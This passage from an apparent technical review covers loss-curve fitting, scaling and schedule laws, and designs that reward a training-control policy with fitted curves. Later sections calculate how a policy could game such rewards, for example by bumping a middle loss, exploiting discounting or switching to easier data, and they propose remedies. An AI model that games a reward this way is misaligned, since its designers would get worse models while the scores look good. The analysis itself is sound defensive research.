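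A longer run is more informative. An exponential fitted at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 of the power-law run gives a floor of 2.030, but the loss falls below that near step 4,450. An estimated floor that keeps falling as the run continues suggests that the true curve flattens more slowly than an exponential. The designer can also choose the spacing to suit a power law. With steps 100, 200 and 400, each double the last, the three-point formula gives the floor of a power law instead of an exponential, and for this run the result is exactly 2.

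### Which shapes fit real training runs

In *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015) considered eleven formulas for curves of validation accuracy over training steps, including power laws and relatives of exponential decay. They concluded that none of the formulas could describe every curve. In an earlier workshop paper (2014), they had weighted the formulas by how probable each was given the data, but this often selected a single imperfect formula with too much confidence. The 2015 method instead adds the formulas together with positive weights and tracks the uncertainty in all the parameters.

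The method stops a run when the estimated chance that it will beat the best network so far drops below 5%. In one image-recognition experiment, this cut the average search time from 40 hours to 18, and the search still found equally good networks. However, stopping poor runs only requires a forecast accurate enough to identify runs that are clearly worse, whereas a fitted-curve reward depends on the predicted value itself.

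Domhan and colleagues also say that Freeze-Thaw did not work well for deep networks, possibly because it relies on one kind of curve. Their source is a personal communication with Freeze-Thaw's inventors, not a published comparison. *Bayesian Optimization for Iterative Learning* (2019) describes a related failure with students trained by reinforcement learning, whose scores fluctuate a lot. Whenever the score dropped sharply, the exponential-decay model predicted a poor final result and Freeze-Thaw ended the run, discarding good settings along with bad ones.

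Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared the two shapes more directly in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*. They trained a language model at one learning rate for 8,000 steps, cut the rate, and measured how much lower the loss became than it would have been without the cut. This extra reduction grew to about 0.09 over the following steps. As in the calculated example, the best exponential fit flattened out too soon, reaching only 0.079 while the real reduction was still growing. A power law followed the reduction more closely.

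Some methods leave out the floor. *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts how well a language model will do after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), fits a straight line to the logarithm of the early losses, which amounts to assuming exponential decay towards zero. Extending such a line to step 10,000 would give a loss of about 0.32 for the power-law run above, instead of 2.02. *TuneAhead* avoids this problem because it uses only the line's slope, as one of several signals.

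Recent forecasting methods tend to learn curve shapes from examples instead of assuming a formula. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses past curves from networks trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on 35 datasets. Its forecasts clearly beat power-law fits, especially when little of the new curve was available. In *ICICLE*, Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026) train a small forecasting network on artificial curves that include extreme noise and runs whose loss diverges. In searches for good settings, it did about as well as an earlier network with more than eleven times as many parameters. But according to the overview in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026), simple predictors based on early values can compete with learned ones at some levels of compute.

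### Curves over dataset size and model size

Much of the evidence for power laws comes from curves over dataset size or model size, where each point is from a separate, finished run, rather than from curves over the steps of a single run. The loss halfway through a long run differs from the final loss of a run half as long, because the shorter run would already have completed its learning-rate schedule. Luo and colleagues find that a law based on final losses becomes biased when applied to the middle of a run. The studies below therefore show how reliable curve fitting is in general, but they don't settle which formula suits a single run.

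*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews decades of work on how error changes with dataset size and finds no universal formula. A power law with a floor often fits well, but there are clear exceptions. In one study it covers, of decision trees on 121 datasets, at least one candidate formula fitted well on 86 of them. Exponential decay had the lowest error on 64 of those 86 and the power law on 13. The study scored the formulas only on the points used to fit them, so it did not test extrapolation. In another study, neural networks learning artificial tasks showed exponential curves when the inputs were binary and power laws when they were real numbers.

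Both shapes are also possible in theory. Viering and Loog describe a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. If two equally common classes lie far apart, it errs only when all n training examples come from the wrong class, so its average error is 2^(−n). If the classes overlap, the error can instead approach its floor as a power law.

Some curves fit neither formula. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured error against training-set size for a wide range of learning algorithms on 72 datasets. About 14% of the curves either got significantly worse with more data at some point or broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns. This rose to 28% for one common type of neural network, although rescaling the inputs removed most of the problem. Power-law fits had a typical squared error more than ten times as large on curves that got worse at some point as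 on the others, even within the range of the data. Yan and colleagues also note that using fitted formulas to choose an algorithm often works no better than comparing the last measured values.

The best-known fit over model and dataset size comes from the work on Chinchilla, a language model. With N parameters and D training tokens, its estimated loss is

L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

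*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points and obtained 2,085 instead of 410.7 for the last numerator, with a standard error of 1,293. The number is uncertain partly because it describes the loss from training on a single token, which is far outside the data. Multiplying it by five and adding 0.064 to the exponent leaves the predicted loss at 100 billion tokens unchanged. Rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises that prediction by 0.04.

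The original work used three methods, and the one based on this formula disagreed with the other two. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the refit resolved the disagreement by fixing problems in the fitting program and avoiding rounded parameters. That paper also finds that Chinchilla's main advice, on how to divide compute between model size and data, is robust. A fit can therefore support a sound decision even when its individual parameters are poorly known, but a reward based on the fitted floor depends directly on one of those parameters.

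The fitting procedure is itself a source of error. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which compares the logarithms of predicted and measured losses and gives outliers less weight than least squares would. For the Chinchilla formula, the program searches from 4,500 combinations of starting parameters and keeps the best result, because a single search can stop at a fit that isn't the best. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that different search algorithms and starting values can produce notably different fits. More than half of the papers that *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed gave little or no information about how they fitted their power laws.

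A close fit does not guarantee a good extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on a large set of training runs, where it explained 99.5% of the variation in the loss. Its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as within it. Fitting the formula to a sparser selection of runs roughly quadrupled the error far outside the range.

### What breaks a smooth curve

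Both formulas assume that training conditions stay the same. A policy that controls training changes those conditions, and the learning rate has the most obvious effect. In the simplified model that Luo and colleagues analyse, the extra loss from batch noise is proportional to the learning rate. A floor fitted to a run with a constant learning rate therefore includes loss that lowering the rate later would remove.

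*Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives a formula, explained below, that shows how large the effect can be. For a language model with 594 million parameters trained for 20,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0002, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.005 over the next 1,000 steps if the rate stays the same, and by 0.047 if it drops to a tenth of that.

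A plain curve fit cannot fit such a drop properly. The formula gives losses of 2.834 at step 19,000, 2.828 at step 20,000 and, after the cut, 2.781 at step 21,000. Because the second drop is larger than the first, the three-point formula returns a floor of 2.835, which is higher than all three losses. A least-squares program that requires a positive A and τ would avoid this error, but it would probably fit a nearly straight line and predict that the loss will keep falling quickly.

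When a schedule restarts by raising the learning rate again, the loss rises too, and the shape of the rest of the curve depends on when the rate comes down. Tissue and colleagues also observed a delay: after the rate changes direction, the loss continues its earlier trend for some time, so a fit made just after the change would miss the effect.

Training loss depends on which examples the student sees, so changing the data can shift the curve immediately. If a teacher switches to easier text, the training loss falls even if the student has learned nothing. Validation loss on a fixed set avoids this jump, but the new data can still change how fast that loss falls and where it levels off. Tissue and colleagues state their law only for runs with the same training and validation data. When they apply it to continued training of an existing model, they assume the data don't change, arguing that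 a higher learning rate usually affects the loss much more than new data do.

Students can also improve suddenly. Yan and colleagues found abrupt drops in error as the training set grew, mainly for neural networks. Neither formula would predict such a drop when fitted to a curve that has been flat for a long time. A language model's overall loss is smooth because it averages over many separate things to learn. A narrow task has fewer of them, so its loss may be less smooth.

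### Predicting the loss from the schedule

If the schedule causes much of the irregularity, it can be part of the formula. The law that Tissue and colleagues propose is

L(s) = L_0 + A·S_1^(−α) − C·S_2

where s is the training step. S_1 is the sum of all the learning rates so far, and it replaces the number of steps in the power law, since a step at a high rate moves the student further. S_2 measures how far the rate has come down from its peak, and it spreads the effect of each change over the steps that follow:

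S_2 = Σ_i Σ_(k≤i) (η_(k−1) − η_k)·λ^(i−k)

Here η_k is the learning rate at step k, i runs from 1 to s, and λ is 0.999 in the paper's experiments. When the learning rate is constant, S_2 is zero and the law reduces to an ordinary power law in training steps.

They fitted the law to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant rate and one in which the rate fell along a cosine curve. The result for the model with 594 million parameters was

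L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429·S_1^(−0.550) − 0.411·S_2

This formula then predicted the losses of 60,000-step runs under learning-rate schedules it had not been fitted to, including one that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. The average error was about 0.2%, or roughly 0.005 in loss. The approach also needs much less data than fitting final losses. By the paper's count, getting 100 final losses from runs of 1,000 to 100,000 steps takes 5.05 million steps, while a single 50,000-step run supplies more than enough points to fit the formula.

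If the learning rate drops to zero at step 20,000 in the example above, the law predicts that the loss will fall by 0.052 over the next 1,000 steps, but a student with a learning rate of zero cannot change. Luo and colleagues prove that minimising the law's predicted loss leads to a degenerate schedule, so the predicted loss is unsafe as a target for optimisation.

Their own formula, the multi-power law, makes the effect of each cut depend on the training that follows it:

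L(t) = L_0 + A·(S_1 + S_W)^(−α) − B·Σ_k (η_(k−1) − η_k)·G_k

G_k = 1 − (C·η_k^(−γ)·S_k + 1)^(−β)

S_1 now sums only the learning rates after warmup, the initial phase in which the rate rises to its peak, and S_W is the sum of the warmup rates. S_k is the sum of the rates from step k on. G_k starts near zero and approaches 1 as training continues, following a power law rather than an exponential, so each cut in the rate takes effect gradually.

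Luo and colleagues fitted both laws to three runs of up to 24,000 steps and tested them on other schedules, some 72,000 steps long. For models of 25, 100 and 400 million parameters, the multi-power law had an average absolute error of 0.004 to 0.005, and the earlier law had one of 0.005 to 0.007. Repeating a run with different random seeds changed the loss by about 0.001. The fit got slightly worse at higher peak learning rates and on long runs.

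They also had a program search for the learning-rate schedule with the lowest predicted final loss, requiring that the rate never rise, and then trained models with the schedules it found. These models reached a final loss more than 0.02 lower than models trained with the standard cosine schedule, a gap several times the law's average error. This is the most encouraging evidence for optimising against a fitted loss formula, although the program could change only the learning rate.

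Other laws build on the same idea. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) predicts the effect of a schedule from the loss curve at a constant rate and the amount of gradient noise. A single adjustable number, 0.21, worked well across different schedules, model sizes and run lengths on an image dataset. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) separates the loss into a floor, a part that shrinks with the sum of the learning rates, and a noise part that each step adds to and later steps gradually remove:

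L_k = L_∞ + S(t_k) + Σ_(j≤k) K(t_k − t_j)·η_j²

Here t_k is the sum of the rates up to step k, and S and K both fall roughly as power laws. The paper fitted this law to a run whose rate fell in steps, then used it to predict the loss curve for a schedule that holds the rate constant before lowering it. The models had up to a billion parameters. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) extends the approach to schedules that also change the batch size.

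A loss law can also counter short-horizon bias directly. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) fitted a law to the first 20,000 or 32,000 steps of three runs with different warmup lengths, then used it to choose a warmup length for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. This worked better than using the warmup length that had done best in the short runs.

These laws work only if they include whatever changes between runs. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the functional scaling law to four runs of a 124-million-parameter model. They tested it on new learning-rate schedules and on runs with Hyperball, a training method that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. They also tried a version that replaces the learning rate with the effective learning rate, which is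 the learning rate divided by the size of the weights. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors.

| Test runs | Error with learning rate | Error with effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| New schedules | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Hyperball | 0.251 | 0.021 |

With the ordinary learning rate, the formula's error on the Hyperball runs was ten times its error on the new schedules. The formula had no term for the size of the weights, which had not mattered much in the runs used for fitting. Liu and colleagues could fix the formula because they knew what had changed. An agent that rewrites the training code can change many more things, and the designer may not know which ones the formula leaves out.

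## What goes wrong when the policy is paid by the fitted curve?

A fitted curve can be wrong by accident, for example because its formula has the wrong shape. Once the reward depends on the curve, the policy also has an incentive to distort it in ways that raise the reward. The ways it can do this depend on how the designer computes the reward from the curve and whether the policy's own losses are used in the fit.

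### Three ways to turn a curve into a reward

Let L̂(t) be the fitted curve, L_t the measured loss at step t, and T the planned last step.

| Design | Reward | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | −L̂(T) | A low forecast for the end of the run |
| Beating the curve | L̂(t) − L_t | A measured loss below the forecast for that step |
| Equivalent steps | The t* at which L̂(t*) = L_t | A loss that a reference run would need many steps to reach |

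Only the predicted-loss reward estimates how a run would have ended if the designer had not stopped it early. The other two rewards compare a curve with a measured loss, so they save computation only if the designer measures early and accepts short-horizon bias. They are meant to make scores comparable between stages of a run, or between students whose losses differ.

Most of the calculations below use the made-up run from the last section. Its true loss at step t is 2 + 2/√t, but an exponential fitted at steps 100, 200 and 300 estimates a floor of 2.095 instead of 2. The results are calculations of what each reward would give a policy, not observations of trained policies.

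At step 1,000 the exponential predicts a loss of 2.095, but the run's loss is 2.063. A policy rewarded for beating the curve therefore receives 0.032, although it has only let the run continue. If the program rewards the policy this way every 100 steps from step 400 to step 1,000, the rewards total 0.133, while the loss has fallen by only 0.052 since step 300.

This bonus does no harm if all runs have the same length and the curve is fixed in advance, because every policy gets it. It matters when the policy decides how long to train or how to divide computation among several students, because the policy then gains by favoring students whose losses flatten more slowly than the formula assumes. A power law can make the opposite error. On the last section's exponential run, it would penalize the policy by 0.146 at step 10,000 for ordinary training.

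The equivalent-steps reward inverts the curve. For a power law F + B·t^(−c), the answer is

t* = (B/(L − F))^(1/c)

With the true curve 2 + 2/√t, a loss of 2.02 corresponds to 10,000 steps. If the designer sets the floor at 2.01 and keeps the rest of the formula the same, that loss corresponds to 40,000 steps. A floor of 2.001 still raises the number to 11,080, because the formula divides by the small difference between the loss and the floor.

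A loss below the assumed floor has no equivalent number of steps, but a program that doesn't check for this may return one anyway. With c = 0.5, the formula squares B/(L − F), so the result is positive even when L − F is negative. If the assumed floor is 2.03, a loss of 2.02 scores 40,000 steps and a better loss of 2.01 scores only 10,000.

This reward also encourages risk-taking. Suppose one policy always ends at a loss of 2.02, while another ends at 2.01 or 2.03 with equal probability. With the correct curve, the first receives a reward of 10,000 steps and the second receives 40,000 or 4,444, an average of 22,222. Measurement noise raises the average reward in the same way. Rewarding the logarithm of the steps reduces the second policy's advantage, making its variable outcome worth as much as a certain 13,333 steps.

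### Bending the fit

The predicted-loss reward is the most exposed, because the policy's own losses determine the curve. Let F be the floor from the last section's three-point formula, and let D = L_1 + L_3 − 2·L_2 be the formula's denominator. Differentiating the formula shows how much a small change in each loss moves the floor:

- first loss: (L_3 − F)/D = 0.63
- middle loss: −2(L_2 − F)/D = −2.86
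- last loss: (L_1 − F)/D = 3.22

The numbers are for the example run. They add up to 1 because raising all three losses by the same amount raises the floor by that amount. The middle number is negative for any curve that falls and flattens out, so a higher loss halfway through lowers the predicted floor. Using more measurements weakens the effect of each one, but the pattern remains. When a least-squares exponential fits the data closely, small increases in the latest losses still raise the floor, and those somewhere in the middle still lower it.

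Larger changes have larger effects than these numbers suggest.

| Change to the measured losses | Predicted floor |
|---|---|
| None | 2.095 |
| Middle loss 0.010 higher | 2.013 |
| Middle loss 0.015 higher | 1.477 |
| Middle loss 0.016 higher | −0.690 |
| Last loss 0.020 lower | 1.928 |

As the increase in the middle loss approaches 0.0163, D approaches zero and the predicted floor falls without limit. A language model cannot have a loss of −0.690, since −log p is never negative, but the formula allows it. Just past 0.0163, the predicted floor jumps above all three measured losses. A policy would have to keep the increase below 0.0163, and it could learn to do so by trial and error, because the reward keeps rising up to that point.

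Predicting the loss at step 10,000 instead of the floor limits the exploit, but the limit is too loose to be useful. As D approaches zero, the fitted curve approaches a straight line that reaches −1.98 at that step.

A learning-rate controller might produce such a bump by raising the rate shortly before step 200 and lowering it afterward. This would not improve the student and might make it worse.

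The last row of the table involves only an early cut in the learning rate, with no bump. If the cut lowers the last measurement by 0.02, the predicted floor drops by 0.167 to 1.928, below the true floor of 2. The designer adopted a forecast to avoid rewarding early drops, but the forecast amplifies this one more than eightfold. A formula that includes the learning rate can correct for the cut, but only as accurately as it models the effects of cuts.

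### What happens when the program refits the curve

To reward each action, a designer can refit the curve as new losses arrive and reward the policy for any drop in the predicted final loss. Let P_k be the final loss predicted by fit k. Like loss differences, these rewards telescope when γ = 1, and their sum is P_0 − P_K.

In the example run, refitting the exponential at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 lowers the loss forecast from 2.095 to 2.030. The policy receives a reward of 0.065 because the first forecast was too high, whether or not the policy did anything useful.

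The policy can earn more reward if it acts before the first fit. Suppose it raises the loss at step 300 by 0.01 and the student fully recovers by step 1,000. The first forecast, P_0, is then 2.120 instead of 2.095, and the total reward rises from 0.065 to 0.090. To prevent this, the designer must obtain P_0 before the policy acts, for example from a separate run.

The forecast can also serve as a shaping reward added to a reward that defines the goal. The shaping theorem assumes that the potential Φ, which scores each state, never changes, but every refit changes it. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential may change if each state keeps the score it had when the agent visited it:

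F_t = γ·Φ_(t+1)(s_(t+1)) − Φ_t(s_t)

The intermediate scores cancel as before, so shaping lowers the return from any state by the current score, Φ_t(s_t), provided the potential at the end of a finite run is zero. The current score is already fixed when the policy chooses its next action, so it can't change which action is best. This holds for a curve fitted to the policy's own losses, even if the curve never stops changing.

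Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. One agent received a random potential between 0 and 50 for each state it entered. Another received a random potential between 0 and its distance from the goal, which encouraged it to move away. Both potentials kept changing for all 1,000 episodes. Both agents still learned the 41-step route, but more slowly than an agent without shaping.

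A programmer might prefer to score both states with the newest fit, so that a revision of the curve doesn't look like progress. That reward differs from F_t by a leftover term:

γ·Φ_(t+1)(s_(t+1)) − Φ_(t+1)(s_t) = F_t + [Φ_t(s_t) − Φ_(t+1)(s_t)]

With γ = 1, the leftover terms add Σ[Φ_t(s_t) − Φ_(t+1)(s_t)] to the total reward, and nothing cancels them. When Φ is minus the predicted final loss, each term is positive if the new fit predicts a higher final loss from the old state than the old fit did. Suppose the old fit predicted 2.10 from the old state, while the new fit predicts 2.15 from the old state and 2.12 from the new one. Scoring each state with the fit from its own time gives a reward of 2.10 − 2.12 = −0.02. Scoring both states with the new fit gives 2.15 − 2.12 = +0.03, so a policy could gain from actions that raise the loss predicted from its earlier state.

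A related mistake went unnoticed in a published method. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues wanted an agent to follow any advice an expert could express as a reward. Their method learns a potential, which is a score for each state-action pair, from the advice while the agent learns its task. They argued that shaping shifts each action's value only by the potential's initial value, so starting the potential at zero would leave the best policy unchanged.

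*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the shift is the current potential, Φ_t(s, a), which equals the initial potential only at the first step. Because the shift depends on the action, it can change which action looks best. In a four-square grid with advice to move away from the goal, the original method never settled on the best route, even with more exploration.

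The method works if the agent adds Φ_t(s, a) back when it compares actions, but Behboudian and colleagues found that the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without advice, even when the advice was good. The potential had changed since the program used it to compute earlier rewards, so adding back the latest value overcorrected. The same problem would arise if a designer forecast a separate final loss for each action, such as halving or doubling the learning rate, and used those forecasts as potentials.

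Their alternative keeps the original reward. The agent learns the value of each action from that reward and adds the advice only when choosing an action, with a weight that fades to zero. In the small grid, this agent found the best route whether the advice was good or bad, and good advice sped up learning in two larger tasks. However, they tuned the fading time to 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good, which a designer could not do without knowing how good the advice is.

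### OpenAI's learned hyperparameter optimiser

Almeida and colleagues designed the best-known reward based on a fitted loss curve, for a controller that adjusts the learning rate and other settings during training. They wanted a reward that works for students with very different losses, reflects how hard further improvement is, and can score results that beat every baseline. Earlier work usually ran many baselines and normalised by the best result, which takes too much computation when every training problem is new.

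The paper's scale runs from 0 for a baseline's worst loss to 1 for its best, and a power law fitted to the baseline extends it further. This comes closest to the equivalent-steps design, although the paper describes the mapping only in words. OpenAI's public repository, *LHOPT*, lists code for the inner optimiser (the program that updates the student) and an example training configuration, but does not mention the reward.

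The paper doesn't give the formula for the score, and its description fits at least two formulas that produce very different results. Suppose the baseline's loss follows 2 + 2/√t from step 100 to step 10,000, so that a loss of 2.20 scores 0 and a loss of 2.02 scores 1. The controller reaches 2.01, which the baseline curve would reach at step 40,000. A scale that is linear in equivalent steps gives the controller (40,000 − 100)/(10,000 − 100) = 4.03, while a scale that is linear in their logarithm gives ln 400/ln 100 = 1.30.

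For a single problem, both scales give lower losses higher scores. But one controller has to serve many problems, and Almeida and colleagues designed its inputs so that it can't tell which problem it is working on. A choice might bring one student's loss to 2.01 and leave another at its baseline's worst loss. On the linear scale the two scores average 2.0, twice what the controller would get for matching both baselines. On the logarithmic scale they average 0.65, which is less than it would get for matching both. The extrapolated part of the curve therefore helps determine which students the controller lets do worse so that others can do better.

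The baseline is the controller with its weights averaged over recent updates. The baseline improves as the controller does, so a score of 1 always means the controller did about as well as its recent versions. Running a new baseline for every reward would double the computation, so the program uses each problem four times and needs only one baseline run for every four rewards.

The controller can't change the fitted curve during its own run, because the curve comes from a separate baseline run that happens first. Its behaviour does affect later baselines, but the training method credits an action only with rewards from the same run, so the controller isn't rewarded for weakening later baselines. The final reward also uses a measured loss, not a forecast. Almeida and colleagues don't give the formula for their additional shaping rewards, so it is unclear whether those cancel exactly.

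On almost 4,000 small test problems, the trained controller outperformed 35 combinations of learning rate and schedule for the standard optimiser AdamW in 69% of cases, even though AdamW had twice as many updates. Larger tests gave the following results, where "half time" means half as much training.

| Student and measure | Tuned AdamW | Controller, half time | Controller, full time |
|---|---|---|---|
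| GPT2-Large, test perplexity (lower is better) | 45.6 | 46.1 | 32.5 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet accuracy | 67.3% | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy | 71.4% | 72.9% | 73.5% |

GPT2-Large is a 760-million-parameter language model, and the ResNets are image-recognition networks. AdamW is a weak baseline for ResNets. Tuned gradient descent with a hand-written schedule reached 69.1% and 74.7%, slightly better than the controller. An earlier controller that adjusted gradient descent reached 70.0% and 75.5%.

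The controller also improved a speech-recognition system, but it did worse than the baseline on a shallow recommendation model, with a hit rate of 0.555 against the baseline's 0.640. Almeida and colleagues then recorded a schedule from one language-model run and applied it to larger models. They estimate that it made training 2.5 times as fast, even for models that took up to 300 GPU-days to train.

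In several of these runs, the controller kept settings that gave a better final result, even though it could have reached a lower loss earlier. An undiscounted reward for the final loss should encourage this behavior, which is the opposite of short-horizon bias.

Since the controller observes the validation loss, it might learn to lower that loss in ways that don't carry over to new data. To check, Almeida and colleagues compared the gap between test and validation results in ResNet-18 runs with and without the controller. They found no significant difference in loss (p = 0.14) or in two measures of accuracy (p = 0.68 and 0.36). The same comparison detected more overfitting with plain gradient descent than with AdamW, so it could find such differences. However, it used points from all of training, while the controller targets the end of training, and there were few final points to compare.

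They also looked for a loophole in the controller's actions. The controller could save the student's state and return to it later, and its settings had upper and lower limits. In principle, it could have pushed a setting to its limit to work out the starting value, then restarted with that knowledge. They didn't observe this, though the controller did restart training when it diverged.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the reward. Almeida and colleagues did not train a controller on plain final loss for comparison, and they leave trying their reward with other learned optimisers to future work. The system's success shows that a controller trained on a fitted-curve reward can perform well, but not whether the power law helped or how accurate its extrapolations were.

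### Forecasts used without reinforcement learning

It is hard to find published experiments that use reinforcement learning to lower a loss forecast made from the student's own unfinished run. Two related approaches use forecasts to control training without training a policy, and each shows a different part of the problem.

Luo and colleagues, for example, searched for learning-rate schedules by minimising the final loss predicted by their multi-power law. That law was only slightly more accurate than the earlier one by Tissue and colleagues, so a designer going by accuracy alone might have used either.

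Minimising them gives very different schedules. Luo and colleagues proved that the earlier law's best schedule keeps the rate at its peak and then drops it to zero in at most two steps. The proof treats a schedule as a series of cuts. Making a cut x steps before the end has a value proportional to

M·(1 − λ^x) − x

where M is a positive number and λ is slightly below 1. The first term is the predicted benefit of the cut, which levels off as x grows, and the second is the cost of training at a lower rate for x steps. Their difference has a single peak, so the law recommends making the whole cut at that point, which wastes the remaining steps.

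The schedule derived from the multi-power law instead lowered the learning rate gradually over roughly the last quarter of a 24,000-step run. Students trained this way reached a lower loss than those trained with the cosine schedule or with a tuned schedule that holds the rate steady before lowering it. For a billion-parameter model, the average score on six language tasks was also about one point higher than with the cosine schedule, although the score on one task was very slightly lower.

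Accuracy on ordinary schedules is therefore a poor guide to whether a law is safe to optimise. The search selects schedules with unusually low forecast losses, and these may be unlike any schedule used to test the law. A policy that writes training code would have more freedom to find such cases than this search, which could only lower the learning rate from a fixed peak.

The other approach sets the mix of training data. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Data Optimization*, divide a student's training text into domains such as web pages and computer code. During training, their program fits a separate power law to the loss on each domain, with the number of examples n in place of the number of steps. The expected improvement per new example is the slope of this curve,

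c·(L̂(n) − F)/n

The program favors domains with steep curves, after adjusting for each domain's share of the full dataset and of recent training. It refits the curves regularly, averages the resulting mixes over time and gives every domain at least 1% of the training.

The long-range forecasts were poor. In 60,000-step runs, curves fitted at steps 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 consistently overestimated the final loss, probably because the learning rate fell later in the run. But the fits were accurate over small numbers of steps, and the program uses each one only briefly.

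The made-up run shows why rewarding the slope is safer than using the floor. At step 300, the wrong exponential gives a slope of 0.000168 per step, 13% below the true 0.000192, but it puts the remaining distance to the floor at 0.021 when the true distance is 0.115. The data determine the slope fairly well even when the formula is wrong, whereas the floor depends almost entirely on the formula. But a reward based on the slope measures only near-term progress, which brings back short-horizon bias.

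The students with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 59.0% on seven language tests, compared with 58.5% for students trained on the dataset's natural mix. Their validation loss was lower on two collections of filtered web text but slightly higher on the dataset they were trained on. Jiang and colleagues use a fixed rule rather than a policy that learns to raise the scores, so these experiments don't test whether such a policy would exploit the fits.

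### Testing the remedies

**Freezing the curve**, by fitting it before the policy acts and never changing it, means the policy can't distort the fit or benefit from a bad start. The baseline run in OpenAI's system serves this purpose. A curve with the wrong shape can still affect the choice between students or run lengths, as in the example where the reward for continuing is 0.032. Freezing also gives up the main advantage of a forecast, because the reward must come from a measured loss and the designer has to finish the run or judge it early.

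A lower limit on the floor prevents impossible forecasts such as −0.690. If the designer knows that the floor can't be below 1.9 and sets the limit there, the learning-rate cut in the example still earns its full reward, because its forecast of 1.928 is allowed. The policy can also reach the limit by raising the middle loss by 0.0128. The policy's gain can't exceed 0.195, but every policy that reaches the limit gets the same reward, so the reward no longer distinguishes good training from bad.

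Bounds on other parameters can make a fit more reliable. When Luo and colleagues tried a common fitting algorithm, it sometimes ended with one exponent very large and a related coefficient near zero, which made their power law nearly exponential. They suggest keeping the exponents between 0 and 1. This guards against a bad fit to data that hasn't been gamed, which is a different problem from a policy that chooses the data.

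Bending the curve makes the fit more sensitive to noise, so a designer could penalise uncertain forecasts by adding a multiple of their standard error to the predicted loss. If each measured loss has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the three-point floor is σ times the square root of the sum of its squared sensitivities to the three losses. That is 4.35σ for the honest run and 27.7σ after the middle loss is raised by 0.01.

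With σ = 0.001, the results are as follows.

| Penalty | Honest run | Bump of 0.005 | Bump of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.095 | 2.073 | 2.013 |
| Two standard errors | 2.104 | 2.091 | 2.068 |
| Four standard errors | 2.112 | 2.108 | 2.124 |

With a penalty of two standard errors, the policy gains less from the larger bump but still gains. With a penalty of four, it no longer gains from the larger bump, but the smaller one still gains it 0.004. The penalty does stop the penalized forecast from falling without limit as D approaches zero, because the standard error grows faster than the forecast falls.

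It doesn't protect against a wrong formula, however, because the standard error is calculated as if the formula were right. The honest forecast of 2.095 is about 17 standard errors above the run's true loss at step 10,000, so a designer who relied on the standard error would be very confident in a wrong forecast.

**Settling on the real final loss.** The program can use forecasts during the run and replace the last one with the measured final loss. With γ = 1, the changes in the forecast then add up to

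P_0 − L_T

If P_0 is set before the policy acts, the total reward depends only on the final loss, however bad the forecasts in between were. Those forecasts affect when the policy receives the reward but not how much it receives.

Discounting spoils this. Suppose the first forecast of the final loss is 2.095. An early cut in the learning rate lowers the forecast to 1.928, but the true final loss is 2.03. Without the cut, the forecast stays at 2.095 and the final loss is 2.02. The table assumes that the final settlement comes 100 decisions after the cut.

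| Policy | Total reward, γ = 1 | Total reward, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Early cut | 0.065 | 0.129 |
| No cut | 0.075 | 0.027 |

When rewards aren't discounted, the policy that trains the better student earns more, but discounting makes the early gain from the misleading forecast outweigh the later correction.

The obvious drawback is that every run must finish. A cheaper version finishes only a random fraction q of the runs. An unfinished run earns −P, where P is its forecast, and a finished run earns

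−P + (P − L_T)/q

The average reward is then exactly −L_T, so distorting the forecast doesn't raise it, provided the policy can't predict which runs the program will finish. With q = 0.1, the program finishes one run in ten and multiplies its correction by ten.

In exchange for this saving, the correction adds noise with a standard deviation of |P − L_T|·√((1 − q)/q), which is three times the forecast error when q = 0.1. For the honest forecast of 2.095 and a true loss of 2.02, that is about 0.22. Distinguishing two policies whose final losses differ by 0.01 would take thousands of runs. If the forecasts are usually too high by about the same amount, the designer can subtract that amount first, so only the remaining error adds noise. The method therefore saves the most computation when the forecasts are already good. A policy that makes them worse no longer gains reward on average, but the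 added noise slows its training.

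## How can a policy lower the reported loss without training a better model?

Rewarding a policy with the measured final loss instead of a forecast stops it from gaining reward by manipulating the fitted curve. But the measured loss still depends on the data it is averaged over, its units, and the program that computes it. A policy that can change any of these can lower the reported loss without improving the student model.

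### Easier data

Suppose a student has a loss of 0.5 on easy text and 4.0 on hard text. If a share p of the training text is easy, the training loss is

L = 0.5p + 4.0(1 − p) = 4.0 − 3.5p

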